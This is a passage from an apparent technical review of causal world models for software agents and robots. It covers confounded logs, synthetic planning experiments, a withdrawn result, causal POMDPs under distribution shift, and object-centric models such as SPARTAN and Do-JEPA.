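The criticism of R² is sound, but it explains little of the poor results from the tunnel. Gamella and colleagues scored CITRIS on a separate set of images with independent inputs, so correlation between the inputs cannot explain why its learned variables predicted the wrong inputs. Correlated inputs would also tend to raise, not lower, the interventional method's score of 0.285.

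T-MEX is also limited in practice because computing it requires the true values of the latent variables. Researchers have these values in a simulator or a light tunnel. Elsewhere, someone would have to label at least a sample of the images by hand, which causal representation learning is meant to avoid.

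## Software agents: simulating an action before taking it

Many software agents avoid the problem that the methods failed to solve in the light tunnel, because the systems they act on already have named variables, such as the fields of a database or the status of an order. But they have difficulty predicting the consequences of an action. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that updates the structure of a database. The update runs correctly and does what the user asked, but it also removes a constraint that other services rely on, and the harm appears a step or two later.

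An agent could catch such mistakes by simulating an action before taking it. The simplest simulator is an action-conditioned predictor, a network trained on logs to predict the next state from the history and the action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained language models to make these predictions for agent environments in seven domains. An explicit causal model is harder to build and would give the same predictions under some conditions.

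### When prediction is enough

Suppose an online shop logs how many servers its engineers run and how long pages take to load. Let h be the recorded history, a the number of servers, x the next loading time, and u anything unrecorded that affects loading time, such as a surge in visitors. A predictor trained on the logs learns the first quantity below, but an agent choosing the number of servers needs the second.

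P(x | h, a) = Σᵤ P(x | h, a, u) · P(u | h, a)

P(x | h, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(x | h, a, u) · P(u | h)

As with seeing and setting homework, the two quantities differ only in how they weight u. If the engineers had only the recorded history to base their decision on, the decision carries no further information about u. Then P(u | h, a) equals P(u | h), and the two quantities are the same. Yang and colleagues prove this result for robots, and it is equivalent to back-door adjustment with the whole history as the adjustment set.

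Leaving the surge unobserved makes the prediction less certain, but biases it only if the engineers knew something about the surge that isn't in the log.

Agents' own logs often meet this condition. A language model's choice depends on its input text and a random draw, so a complete record of that text contains everything that influenced the choice except the draw. Logs of human actions are riskier. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) gives the example of models trained on videos of people, where software has to infer the actions and the videos don't show what the people knew.

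The logs also have to satisfy positivity, which means that each action must sometimes have been taken in each situation. If the engineers always ran ten servers in the evening, the logs contain no evidence about running five then. *AnyGoal* (2026) warns that a network trained on such data can fit it well by ignoring the action and predicting whatever usually happens next. If an agent used that network to simulate running five servers in the evening, it would get the prediction for ten.

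Even when both conditions hold, the predictor is only suited to questions about the future. Suppose pages took 5 seconds to load with ten servers, when the predictor had predicted 3, and we want to know how long they would have taken with fifteen. The predictor might give 2 seconds, but that ignores the evidence that pages were loading more slowly than predicted that evening. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proposes adding the predicted difference between the two actions to the observed outcome, which gives 5 + (2 − 3) = 4 seconds. On four simulated physical systems, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes before this correction and 86–96% after it, without retraining.

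The correction is exact only if the hidden disturbance adds the same amount to the outcome whichever action the agent takes. A surge in visitors probably doesn't, since extra servers help more when the site is busy.

### When the logs are confounded

Now suppose the engineers heard about each surge from the marketing team, and nobody recorded it. Measure everything relative to its average, and let

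A = U + U_A

X = −0.6A + U + U_X

where U is the surge, A the number of servers, X the loading time, and U, U_A and U_X are independent with variance 1. When the logs show A = 2, the expected surge is 1, so the expected loading time is −1.2 + 1 = −0.2. If an agent sets A = 2 without knowing about any surge, the expected surge is 0 and the expected loading time is −1.2. The predictor would make extra servers look almost useless.

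Testing the predictor on held-out logs would not expose the error, because −0.2 is the correct average in those logs. *Do-JEPA* (2026) makes the same point with a synthetic benchmark in which the model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where an action enters the scene.

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, derive the size of the error for linear systems with normal noise. Let γ be the strength of the hidden cause, V the way it enters the affected part of the system, and μ the difference between its expected value when we see the action and when we set it. The best possible predictor trained on the logs then has a mean squared error, under intervention, of at least

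γ² ‖Vμ‖².

In the shop, γ, V and μ are all 1, so the error is at least 1, on top of the unavoidable noise.

The mistake also spreads to any variable that loading time affects. The extra error there is γ² ‖TVμ‖², where T adds up the effects along every route to that variable. Suppose each unit of loading time directly reduces orders by 0.5 units, but also triggers discount vouchers that raise them by 0.3. Then T = −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, and the squared error in predicted orders is only 0.04. The error would be larger if both routes changed orders in the same direction.

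These formulas compare the predictor with a model that already knows the true effects of actions. They show the possible gain, but an agent can't achieve it just by drawing a graph over the same logs. Somebody must record the hidden cause, randomise some actions or justify another assumption. A learned causal model also has its own errors, which spread along the same routes. Song and Cai prove that the learned model beats the predictor if the error from confounding is larger than the maximum total of these errors.

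The simulations agree with the theory in both extreme cases. Without a hidden cause, the predictor's squared error was 0.043, compared with 0.040 for a model given the true graph. With γ = 1, the predictor's error rose to 16.3, while the error of the model given the true graph stayed at 0.040.

### Seven synthetic systems

Madapathi's experiments test whether a causal model helps when there is no confounding. The training data come from systems in which a program sets one randomly chosen variable to a random value at half of the time steps. An ordinary predictor could therefore learn the right answers, given enough data. Madapathi hypothesizes that a causal model needs less data, because it learns one mechanism per variable and can recombine the mechanisms to predict the effects of actions that are absent from the training data.

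Five systems have 10 variables and two have 20, each with a random graph. Every variable depends on its direct causes one step earlier, plus noise. The causal model, AC-LSCM, has a small neural network for each variable and learns which arrows between variables to keep. An action replaces the network for the variable it sets.

A planner then uses the model to choose among six candidate actions.

1. Simulate each action three steps ahead.
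2. Discard any action that would push a chosen safety variable past its threshold.
3. If none remain, take no action and defer. Otherwise choose the action that does most for a separate goal variable.

The safety variable is the one with the most direct and indirect causes, so the planner usually has to trace an action's effects through the graph. Scores are scaled so that a planner with the true equations gets 0 and one that assumes actions change nothing gets 1. On one 10-variable system, these two planners chose unsafe actions in 3.7% and 37.7% of episodes, respectively. The planner using the causal model did so in 7.6%, for a score of (7.6 − 3.7) / (37.7 − 3.7) = 0.11.

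The baselines were three unstructured networks: a VAE, a small Dreamer-style model and a small Transformer. Madapathi tested each as trained and again with a wrapper, which overwrites the variable that the action sets and leaves the network to predict everything else. With the wrapper, a baseline treats actions the same way the causal model does.

| Excess violations | Causal model | Best baseline with wrapper | Best baseline without wrapper | Causal model on latent factors |
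|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 20 variables, action sets two | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The first row's difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The second row is the best evidence for the hypothesis. No model had seen an action that set two variables, and the causal model was safer than each baseline in at least 13 of 15 pairs. The results for 20 variables are less certain, although they look just as good, because they come from only two graphs. Against the baseline that scored 0.53, the paired difference was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.12.

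In every row but the first, the wrapper closes more than half the gap between the best unaided baseline and the causal model. An engineer who knows which variable an action sets can therefore get much of the benefit without a causal graph.

The rest of the benefit seems to come from having separate mechanisms and, in larger systems, from leaving out arrows. With 500 training steps, the causal model had removed no arrows but scored 0.29 on two-variable actions, about 0.08 better than the best baseline with a wrapper. With 20 variables and the full training data, forcing it to keep every arrow worsened its score on those actions from 0.40 to 0.53, about level with the best baseline.

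When it was allowed to drop arrows, it recovered the 10-variable graphs exactly in all 15 runs. Even a model given the true graph scored 0.24 on one-variable actions, so most remaining errors came from estimating the mechanisms and the current state from noisy data.

### Why latent factors made the planner worse

The causal model in the last column of the table compresses its observations into latent factors, then learns the graph over those factors. It did worse than every baseline. An instruction to set variable 3 changes latent factor 3, but nothing in training makes factor 3 correspond to variable 3. This is the labelling problem from the light tunnel, and here the planner acted on the factors without first matching them to the variables.

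The model's one-step predictions on 10 variables were nearly as good as the baselines', so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the fault. The fault showed up when the wrapper handled the actions on the observed variables instead, and the score fell from 0.68 to 0.34.

A version with learned factors still scored 0.20 on one-variable actions, the best of any model tested. It kept all its arrows and was trained on pairs of outcomes under different actions with the same noise. Such pairs are easy to produce in a simulator but usually impossible to get elsewhere.

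### The withdrawn 36-fold claim

An earlier version of Madapathi's paper reported that the causal model violated safety limits 36 times less often than a Transformer (0.5% against 18%). Madapathi reran the experiments, found two faults and withdrew the claim.

In every run, the model had learned a graph with no arrows. Its graph error on the main system was 8, which the first version presented as a sign of accuracy, but the true graph had 8 arrows and the model had missed them all. The task also didn't require a graph, because each action set the safety or goal variable directly. A model only had to predict that setting a variable to 2 makes it 2. The unsafe values lay outside the range used in training, where the Transformer extrapolated badly. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%, and the other two baselines had no violations.

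The model was readable, and a printout of the learned graph would have revealed the first fault immediately, but at first nobody read it.

The corrected results still come from favourable conditions, because the simulated systems have the same form as the causal model and the planner is given exactly which variables each action sets. None of the experiments involves a language model.

### Tool use and household tasks

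Song and Cai tested language-model agents using CausalCompose, a method that treats a system as a set of modules, such as payment and shipping. It searches the logs for cases where an action in one module is followed by a change in another, and keeps a dependency if the pattern recurs with a consistent direction and delay. Before the agent acts, CausalCompose checks the action's prerequisites, predicts its effects and requests a revision if it finds a conflict. Afterwards, it compares the outcome with the prediction.

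The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on two customer-service benchmarks from τ-bench, where agents use a company's software tools, and on ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks described in text. The sequence model is an ordinary predictor.

| Benchmark | No world model | Sequence model | True causal graph | CausalCompose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 38.1 | 33.3 | 52.4 | 54.9 |
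| τ-bench, airline | 18.2 | 33.3 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| ALFWorld | 41.8 | 37.3 | 42.5 | 49.6 |

Song and Cai emphasise their model's gains over the sequence model, which are 21.5, 5.7 and 12.2 percentage points. But on two of the three benchmarks, the agent did worse with the sequence model than with no world model. On ALFWorld, their model's gain over no world model is 7.8 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −4 to +20 based on 134 tasks.

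Gains on the other benchmarks were small in absolute terms. On APIBank, a test of calling software tools, success rose from 3.6% to 4.6% with the discovered graph and 5.7% with the true graph. On ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, the score rose from 14.8 to 17.7, and the agent made 42% fewer model calls.

The graph doesn't explain much of the improvement. Agents given the true graph did worse than CausalCompose on all three main benchmarks, and worse than the sequence model on the airline tasks. In a separate τ-bench test, highlighting the current goal raised success with the true graph from 45% to 75%, without changing the graph. CausalCompose also checks actions before and after they happen, which might help even an agent without a causal model.

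It is also unclear whether hidden common causes, the subject of the theory, affected these benchmarks. If they did, the method is vulnerable because it treats every logged action as roughly an intervention. For example, an agent might update payments for an unrecorded reason that also affects shipping, which would produce the kind of regular pattern that CausalCompose accepts. Song and Cai's guarantee about recovering the graph covers missed dependencies but not false ones.

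They do not name the language model behind the agents, and they describe the results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

### Language models that query a causal simulator

In *Language Agents Meet Causality*, Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a causal simulator learned from images. They used BISCUIT, a causal representation learning method that assumes each variable has its own pattern of responding to actions. They then linked the learned variables to names with a small set of labelled images, so the simulator could take an action and return the resulting state, both in words.

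The planner was LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters. It proposed actions, the simulator predicted their results, and the planner rated the results to find the best one. In the baseline, LLaMA 3 also predicted the results, using a description of the environment and two examples. One environment was a small grid with cars and traffic lights, and the other was a simulated kitchen.

| Test | Causal simulator | Language model alone |
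|---|---|---|
| Grid: predicting 1 step | 95% | 39% |
| Grid: predicting 8 steps | 76% | 0.5% |
| Grid: completing 8-step plans | 42% | 6% |
| Kitchen: predicting 1 step | 82% | 48% |
| Kitchen: completing 4-step plans | 44% | 11% |

The simulator's advantage grew with the number of steps, because the language model's errors built up faster. But when the action was picking up an object, the simulator was right 43% of the time, compared with 69% for the language model. Gkountouras and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the simulator treats an object's three coordinates as independent.

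The comparison doesn't show that causal structure made the difference. The grid simulator learned from a million images of its environment, while the language model had two examples. A fairer test would include an ordinary action-conditioned network trained on the same images, which the published comparison lacks. Because the data came from random actions, an ordinary network would not have faced confounding either. The simulator also needed a lot of data. With 15,000 images instead of a million, the R² between its learned variables and the true ones fell from 0.99 to 0.60.

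Nobody seems to have repeated the test with a current language model. A 2026 survey by Zidan and colleagues still uses the original result as its example of the approach. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) studies a similar combination of language agents and learned simulators, but its large-scale tests mostly use a program that imitates a language model's behaviour. LLaMA 3 8B was a small model even in 2024, and today's models would surely predict a grid of traffic lights far better, so we can't infer much about current agents from the size of the gap.

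A language model can also help build the causal model. In *Causal-aware Large Language Models* (2025), the language model proposes variables and a graph from a description of the environment, then corrects the graph as an agent acts. If changing one variable changes others, the language model records that variable as their cause. As with the gene experiments, this shows that an effect exists but not whether it is direct.

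### Planning for a changed environment

An agent's model can also go out of date. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, consider a delivery rover that learned to drive in cities with mild weather and then moves somewhere with different friction or visibility. An ordinary predictor would start making mistakes without indicating which part of it was wrong. Ceriscioli and Mohan propose treating the change as an intervention on one or more mechanisms and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

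The causal POMDP framework extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of planning when an agent can't see the full state of its environment. The agent keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. In a causal POMDP, each state variable has its own transition mechanism, and the agent's belief also covers which shift, if any, has occurred.

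A shift redistributes the probabilities of a variable's values. Suppose the rover's wheels normally grip 90% of the time and slip 10% of the time, and that ice turns half of the grips into slips. On ice, they grip 45% of the time and slip 55%. If the rover starts with a 20% belief in ice and then slips, its belief becomes

(0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.58.

A second slip raises it to 0.88. What the rover has learned about its battery and camera still applies.

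The rover then uses this belief to choose a route. Suppose a fast route is worth 10 points on a dry road and −10 on ice, while a slow route is worth 4 on either. If p is the probability of ice, the fast route has an expected value of 10 − 20p, so the rover should take it when p is below 0.3. One slip is enough to raise p above that threshold and make the slow route the better choice.

The value of each plan is a straight line in p, and the value of the best plan at each p is given by the highest line. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the optimal value is still piecewise linear and convex for any number of states and steps when the shift is unknown. Standard POMDP algorithms depend on this property. For a finite list of shifts the result is unsurprising, because the shift can be treated as one more hidden variable that never changes. Their proof also covers continuous ranges of shifts.

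The paper contains no experiments, and someone still has to specify which shifts are possible. This matters because the kind of intervention it uses can turn any distribution into any other. If every mechanism might have changed in any way, the old model would be useless, so the rover benefits only if most mechanisms stayed the same.

Observing the new distribution may not reveal the shift either. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a coin that used to be fair and now lands heads 75% of the time. Half of its tails may have become heads, or all of its tails may have become heads and half of its heads may have become tails. Both shifts fit this coin, but for a coin that used to land heads 90% of the time, the first would produce 95% heads and the second 55%.

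## Robots that push and grasp: causal models learned from sensor data

The rover and most of the software agents started with named variables, but a robot arm usually starts with camera images, so its world model has to identify the objects on the table and then determine which of them affect one another. The causal arrows between objects also change from moment to moment.

Yang and colleagues use the example of an arm that pushes a red block, which may then strike a blue one. Suppose the blue block sits 4 cm beyond the red one and both slide without bouncing. If the length of the push is *a*, in centimetres, the red block moves by *a* and the blue block by max(0, *a* − 4). A 3 cm push leaves the blue block where it is, and a 10 cm push moves it 6 cm.

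### Arrows that come and go

An SCM with a fixed graph can describe this scene. It needs an arrow from the red block to the blue one, because some pushes bring them together, and a mechanism in which the red block has no effect on the blue one when there is a gap between them. But the arrow provides very little information, because it shows only that the red block can affect the blue one. Ten blocks that could all collide need 90 arrows between them, and only one or two might matter in a typical push. The model also has no variable for an eleventh block added to the table.

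Object-based world models avoid both problems by learning functions that apply to any object. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, divide each object's state into changing quantities d, such as position, and constants c, such as mass. Leaving out the noise, object i moves according to

dᵢ(t+1) = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σⱼ f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ),

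where a is the action and the sum covers only the objects that are interacting with i at that moment. For the blue block, f_self predicts no movement, and f_inter adds the 6 cm if the red block arrives. An eleventh block adds terms to the sums but needs no new function.

Sometimes a hidden condition determines which arrows are active. For example, hitting the blue block does nothing if somebody has glued it to the table. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a door that may be locked. Its agent learns one graph for each condition and is rewarded for experimenting where it is unsure of the arrows. The reward is 1 bit for an arrow with a probability of 0.5, but only 0.29 bits for one with a probability of 0.95. In one test on unfamiliar states of a simulated chemistry task, the agent predicted correctly 63% of the time,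 compared with 58% for an earlier method. The spreads were 14 and 10 points respectively, so this is only weak evidence of an improvement.

### Pruning the arrows

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, learn a new graph at every time step with a modified Transformer.

1. The model represents each object as a list of numbers.
2. For each pair of objects, it calculates the probability that one matters to the other's next state, then draws a yes or a no.
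3. A "no" blocks information from passing between the two. Information could still take a detour through a third object in a later layer of the network, so the model counts those routes as well.
4. Training removes as many routes as it can while keeping the prediction error no higher than that of a fully connected model.

The table shows the average number of wrong or missing arrows for SPARTAN, an ordinary Transformer, and a model that learns one fixed graph.

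| Environment | SPARTAN | Transformer | Fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, with altered rules | 1.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 2D physics game | 1.2 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Recorded road traffic | 6.8 | 10.6 | – |

The Transformer's score is inflated because Lei and colleagues used the true graph to choose the cut-off at which its attention counted as an arrow. In the traffic environment, the "true" arrows are people's opinions about which cars matter to a driver. SPARTAN, with its sparser graph, predicted about as accurately as the Transformer in all three environments.

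A more practical test measured how well SPARTAN adapts to changed dynamics. During training, SPARTAN learns a short code for each altered environment, such as one with stronger gravity, and learns which objects the alteration affects. In a new environment, it keeps the rest of the model fixed and searches for the code that best fits a few recordings. With five recordings, it made smaller errors than both alternatives. In environments used in training, it often did as well as when the researchers specified the environment.

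It also handled new combinations of familiar changes. A completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, may have no suitable code, and retraining the whole network would eventually work better.

The result supports the idea behind separate mechanisms, although none of these environments contains a robot arm. A slippery table should change how the blocks slide but not how the arm's joints work.

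### A causal layer for an existing model

In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) insert a causal layer between the encoder and predictor of an existing world model. Training has three stages.

1. Train the encoder and the predictor in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze both and train the causal layer. It learns a matrix of arrow strengths under the same penalty on loops as NOTEARS. Another term ties its outputs to the simulator's true state, such as the objects' positions and velocities.
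3. Freeze the encoder and the causal layer, then retrain the predictor on a blend of the original numbers and the causal layer's version of them.

The resulting graph is fixed, so the arrow from red to blue is either always there or never there.

Ding and colleagues added the layer to eight world models. To test it, they changed one object's state in a recorded scene, reran the simulator and had each model pick the new outcome from a set of candidates. They call these outcomes counterfactuals, although the models don't infer noise from the original outcome. The percentages below are averages over the eight models, calculated from the published scores.

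| Benchmark | Correct without the layer | Correct with it | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies under gravity | 12.4% | 23.7% | 7 of 8 |
| Simulated chemistry | 25.0% | 28.3% | 5 of 8 |
| Pushing 2D shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% | 4 of 8 |
| Pushing 3D cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% | 5 of 8 |

The headline improvement of 102.5% on the gravity benchmark is the mean of eight percentage gains. Two models whose scores rose from about 11% to 41% account for more than two thirds of it. The published table shows a dash instead of the loss where the layer made a model worse, though the text mentions that some scores fell. Each comparison used a single random seed.

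The pushing benchmarks are the most relevant to our two blocks, and the layer's gains on them are small and inconsistent. The layer also made some longer-range predictions less accurate. The best model for 2D shapes identified the correct outcome ten steps ahead 96% of the time without the layer and 86% with it.

An ablation on the gravity benchmark suggests that the fixed graph contributed little to this pattern. One model's score rose from 11.5% to 31.0% with the full method. When Ding and colleagues bypassed the causal layer and kept the other changes to training, the model still scored 27.7%. The graph may still fit gravity better than it fits blocks, because gravity always acts between all three bodies, whereas contacts between blocks come and go.

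They also report that the learned arrows resemble the pattern of influences in the equations of motion. They judged this by eye, and the match can't be complete, because each body pulls on the others, which creates loops that the method doesn't allow.

### Training on the difference a push makes

A model can correctly predict most of a video of a robot pushing blocks without learning much about the push, because most of the picture is the table, the lighting and the blocks that don't move. *Do-JEPA* therefore trains a network on the difference an action makes. The network is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which turns each frame into a list of numbers and predicts the next list instead of the next image.

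1. Save the simulator's complete state, including its random-number generator.
2. Run it forward with the push, then restore the saved state and run it with a reference action, usually doing nothing.
3. Encode both results and subtract one from the other.
4. Train the network so that its own two predictions differ by the same amount.

With a 10 cm push, the red block's position differs by 10 cm between the two runs, and the blue block's differs by 6 cm. A block that was already sliding elsewhere on the table moves the same way in both runs, so its difference is zero.

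The timing of the differences can also reveal causal arrows. If the red block responds in the first frame and the blue block in the second, the red block probably moved the blue one. A slow camera might capture both responses in the same frame, and then the arm could also have hit each block separately. In a synthetic system, the accuracy score for direct arrows fell from 0.999 to 0.549 when two stages of the causal chain occurred between frames.

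The control in the main experiments was a network trained on exactly the same pairs of runs, but as separate examples. For Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, LeWM, on 10,000 pairs. Training on the differences between paired runs lowered the error in the predicted effect by 28% relative to the control and also improved ordinary predictions.

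That 28% applies to the network's internal numbers. When the researchers translated those numbers into movements of the block, the result depended on which actions the network had been trained on. On new, unselected actions that moved the block, the network's error was about 3% higher than the control's. Training on natural sequences of actions instead made the error 13.5% lower on a test set of similar sequences.

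In CausalWorld, where a robot finger pushes a block, the method reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20% after the block's mass and friction changed. But networks trained this way from scratch made errors about 52% larger in ordinary predictions. Fine-tuning an already trained network avoided that increase and still reduced the error in predicted effects by about 13%.

Better predictions of effects did not improve planning. The original LeWM model succeeded in 94% of 50 planning trials on Push-T. After full fine-tuning on differences, it succeeded in 54%. The fine-tuned control succeeded in 58%, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning itself. A small add-on that left the original network frozen reduced effect errors by 5–6% and kept success at 94%. Over 600 trials, success rates with and without the add-on were equivalent to within three percentage points.

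### Comparing pushes in the same situation

Yang and colleagues' design, WhatIf, compares several candidate actions under one inferred situation. The proposal includes derivations and a plan for experiments, but no results yet.

1. From what the robot has seen so far, infer the blocks' mass and friction, along with any momentary disturbance.
2. For each candidate action, generate a graph of the contacts it would create and the strength of each. A push may create an arrow from red to blue, whereas grasping the red block and lifting it may remove that arrow.
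3. Simulate every action with the same mass, friction and disturbance, updating the graph at each step.
4. Choose the action with the best average advantage over the current plan, unless it is too likely to do worse than that plan in the same situation.

If an attempt fails, the robot keeps its estimates of mass and friction for the next one but discards its estimate of the disturbance, which is unlikely to recur. It can also check whether any other action would have worked in that situation. If none would, the failure was not due to the choice of action.

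A planner can compare two pushes more precisely if it simulates both under the same conditions. Suppose the table is equally likely to be slippery or rough. Push A moves the blue block 12 cm on a slippery table and 4 cm on a rough one, and push B moves it 10 cm or 2 cm. If the goal is to move the block far, the planner should choose A, which moves it 2 cm farther on either table. But if it simulates each push once and draws the friction separately, then a quarter of the time it will test A on a rough table and B on a slippery one, and B will seem 6 cm better.

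For M simulations of each action, the variance of the estimated difference is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / M,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two outcomes and ρ is their correlation across shared situations. Separate draws remove the term with ρ. If the standard deviations are equal, sharing reduces the number of simulations needed by a factor of 1 − ρ. With standard deviations of 4 cm and a correlation of 0.9, the planner needs 20 simulations of each push instead of 200 to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.4 cm. Similar pushes usually have highly correlated outcomes, and they are the hardest to rank. Errors that affect both pushes equally, such as misjudging how far a distant block will roll, also cancel.

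This argument is sound, but any simulator that can reuse its random draws gets the same reduction, even an unstructured one with no causal graph. A graph also shows which objects an action can affect, so the planner can copy the predictions for all the others instead of recalculating them.

The limit on harmful switches is less well supported because, as with the sepsis patients, data on each action separately cannot identify the probability of harm. WhatIf obtains this probability by assuming that the inferred mass, friction and disturbance stay the same when the action changes.

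*CAG-WAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a simpler comparison that needs no graph of objects. It uses a video model to predict what will happen with and without each candidate action, then subtracts the score without the action from the score with it. Suppose two pushes score 7 and 6, while leaving the blocks alone scores 8. Ranking the pushes would select the first, but its gain is −1, so the robot should reconsider.

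Subtracting the same 8 from every score cannot change how a robot ranks its actions in a single scene. Guo and colleagues present the subtraction as a way to deal with confounding by the current scene, but the scene is already fixed when the robot compares those actions. The gain is useful because its sign shows whether acting is worthwhile at all.

### What each method needs

Most of these methods need training information that an ordinary camera recording doesn't contain.

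| Method | Graph | Extra information for training |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Changes with the state | A pretrained vision network to help find the objects |
| SPARTAN | Changes with the state | Outlines of the objects, and a label for each altered environment |
| CausalVAE plug-in | Fixed | The simulator's true states, used for alignment |
| Do-JEPA, from pixels | None | A simulator that can restore an exact state |
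| WhatIf (proposal) | Changes with the state and action | None strictly required, but paired simulator runs would help |

SPARTAN's labels identify the environment each recording came from, but not which object the alteration affected. Object outlines are easy to get from a simulator and increasingly easy to get from a vision model. On a real table, nobody can put the blocks back with exactly the same contacts and noise, so two pushes from nearly the same position would give a noisy and possibly biased estimate of the difference that *Do-JEPA* uses.

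### Robots without an explicit causal model

Many robots already plan with learned models that contain no SCM. Zidan and colleagues list the Dreamer series, Meta's V-JEPA 2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos among the main world models, and cite V-JEPA 2 as a simulator for robotic planning. LeWM represents the entire scene with 192 unlabelled numbers. It planned successfully in 94% of trials before anyone tried to improve how it models actions.

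Feng and colleagues compared their object-based model with two unstructured ones, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. The table gives success rates on simulated tasks with unfamiliar combinations of object properties.

| Task | Interaction graphs | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes and pressing switches | 91% | 90% | 95% |
| Household tasks (iGibson) | 79% | 62% | 65% |
| Tabletop tasks (Libero) | 76% | 59% | 69% |

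The object-based model did better on the two household-style benchmarks, though with spreads of 13 to 18 points. TD-MPC2 was best at pushing and switching, the task closest to the two blocks.

These systems also differ in several ways besides the graph. Feng and colleagues start from a vision network pretrained on other images. DINO-WM, an unstructured model that also uses pretrained features, predicted future images almost as well as their object-based model and far better than DreamerV3. On one task, the image errors were 0.007 for the object-based model, 0.009 for DINO-WM and 0.042 for DreamerV3.

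Ablations on Libero give the best evidence for the graph itself. Connecting every object to every other in the graph lowered success from 81% to 63%. Removing the two-level planner, which first chooses which objects should interact and then how to move, lowered it to 58%. Knowing which objects interact seems to help, partly because it gives the planner useful intermediate goals.

Another alternative is a general-purpose model that combines vision and language, which engineers already use as the reasoning component of robot controllers. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,200 questions about first-person videos and robot recordings. The questions included whether an action is possible yet and how to recover from a mistake. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.0 out of 100. The score of a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from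 33.2 to 45.3 after training on a million examples of causal reasoning.

The low scores show that strong general models still miss many physical dependencies. They don't show that an SCM would help, because the small model that scored highest doesn't contain one either and learned from written explanations. That model also had an advantage, since GPT-5.6 Sol generated both its training examples and the benchmark questions. The test measures answers to questions, whereas a robot can push an object, look at the result and try again.

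In these results, the case for explicit causal structure is strongest where conditions change and new data are scarce, as when SPARTAN adapted from five recordings. A fair test would give a large pretrained model the same five recordings, but none of these comparisons does. Apart from SPARTAN's traffic recordings, all the measured gains from causal structure come from simulations.

### Whether a person can read the result

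Object-based models usually store each object in a "slot", a separate list of numbers. A person can often tell what a slot represents by having the model turn it into an image. In *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (2025), such images show the background, the robot and the individual objects in separate slots. A person could use these images to label one slot "red block", but not to tell which of its numbers, if any, represents the block's mass.

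Slots also let researchers replace one object without changing the rest of the scene. *ORD-WM* (2026) swaps a bowl in a simulated scene for bowls of other shapes while the robot arm repeats the same movements. The model predicts that the gripper will lift two of the new bowls but not a third, whose shape makes it hard to grip. These three examples have no accuracy score, but they show a kind of edit that would be very difficult to make in LeWM's 192 numbers.

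The arrows are easier to check than the numbers. In one frame of Pong, the ordinary Transformer's graph included an arrow from the score to the ball, which anyone who knows the game can see is wrong. Lei and colleagues build SPARTAN so that information can pass from one object to another only along a path in the graph. Its arrows therefore show what information the model uses to predict, whether or not they match causal relations in the world.

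In SPARTAN's graph, a missing arrow from the red block to the blue block means only that the red block has no influence on the blue one from its current position, whereas in an ordinary SCM it would rule out a direct effect however large the change. If someone moves the red block 4 cm closer, the arrow may appear. To find out what would happen after a large change, an engineer has to make that change in the model and generate a new graph.

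Engineers can also keep named variables in the model from the start. *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Cannizzaro, 2025) combines SCMs with probabilistic planning and uses counterfactuals to explain a robot's actions afterwards.

With learned slots, even a correct graph leaves out how the objects affect one another. The rule max(0, a − 4) shows at a glance that the blue block stays still until the push exceeds 4 cm. A learned model may make the same predictions, but its rule is spread across a neural network's weights, so an engineer would have to simulate many pushes to find the 4 cm threshold.

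## Trained agents and networks: extracting a causal model from a black box

An engineer who simulates many pushes to find the 4 cm threshold infers a mechanism from a black box's behaviour. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that for a large class of tasks this approach can recover an entire causal model. If an agent keeps choosing well however its environment changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's causal graph and probabilities. This agent can have any architecture and any training, unlike the software agents that are designed to plan with a causal model.

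### What the theorem covers

The agent sees some of the variables in its environment and makes one decision. A known utility function scores that decision, given the state of the environment. Regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. For example, if each correct prediction earns one point, an agent that is right 75% of the time has a regret of 0.05 when the best possible policy is right 80% of the time.

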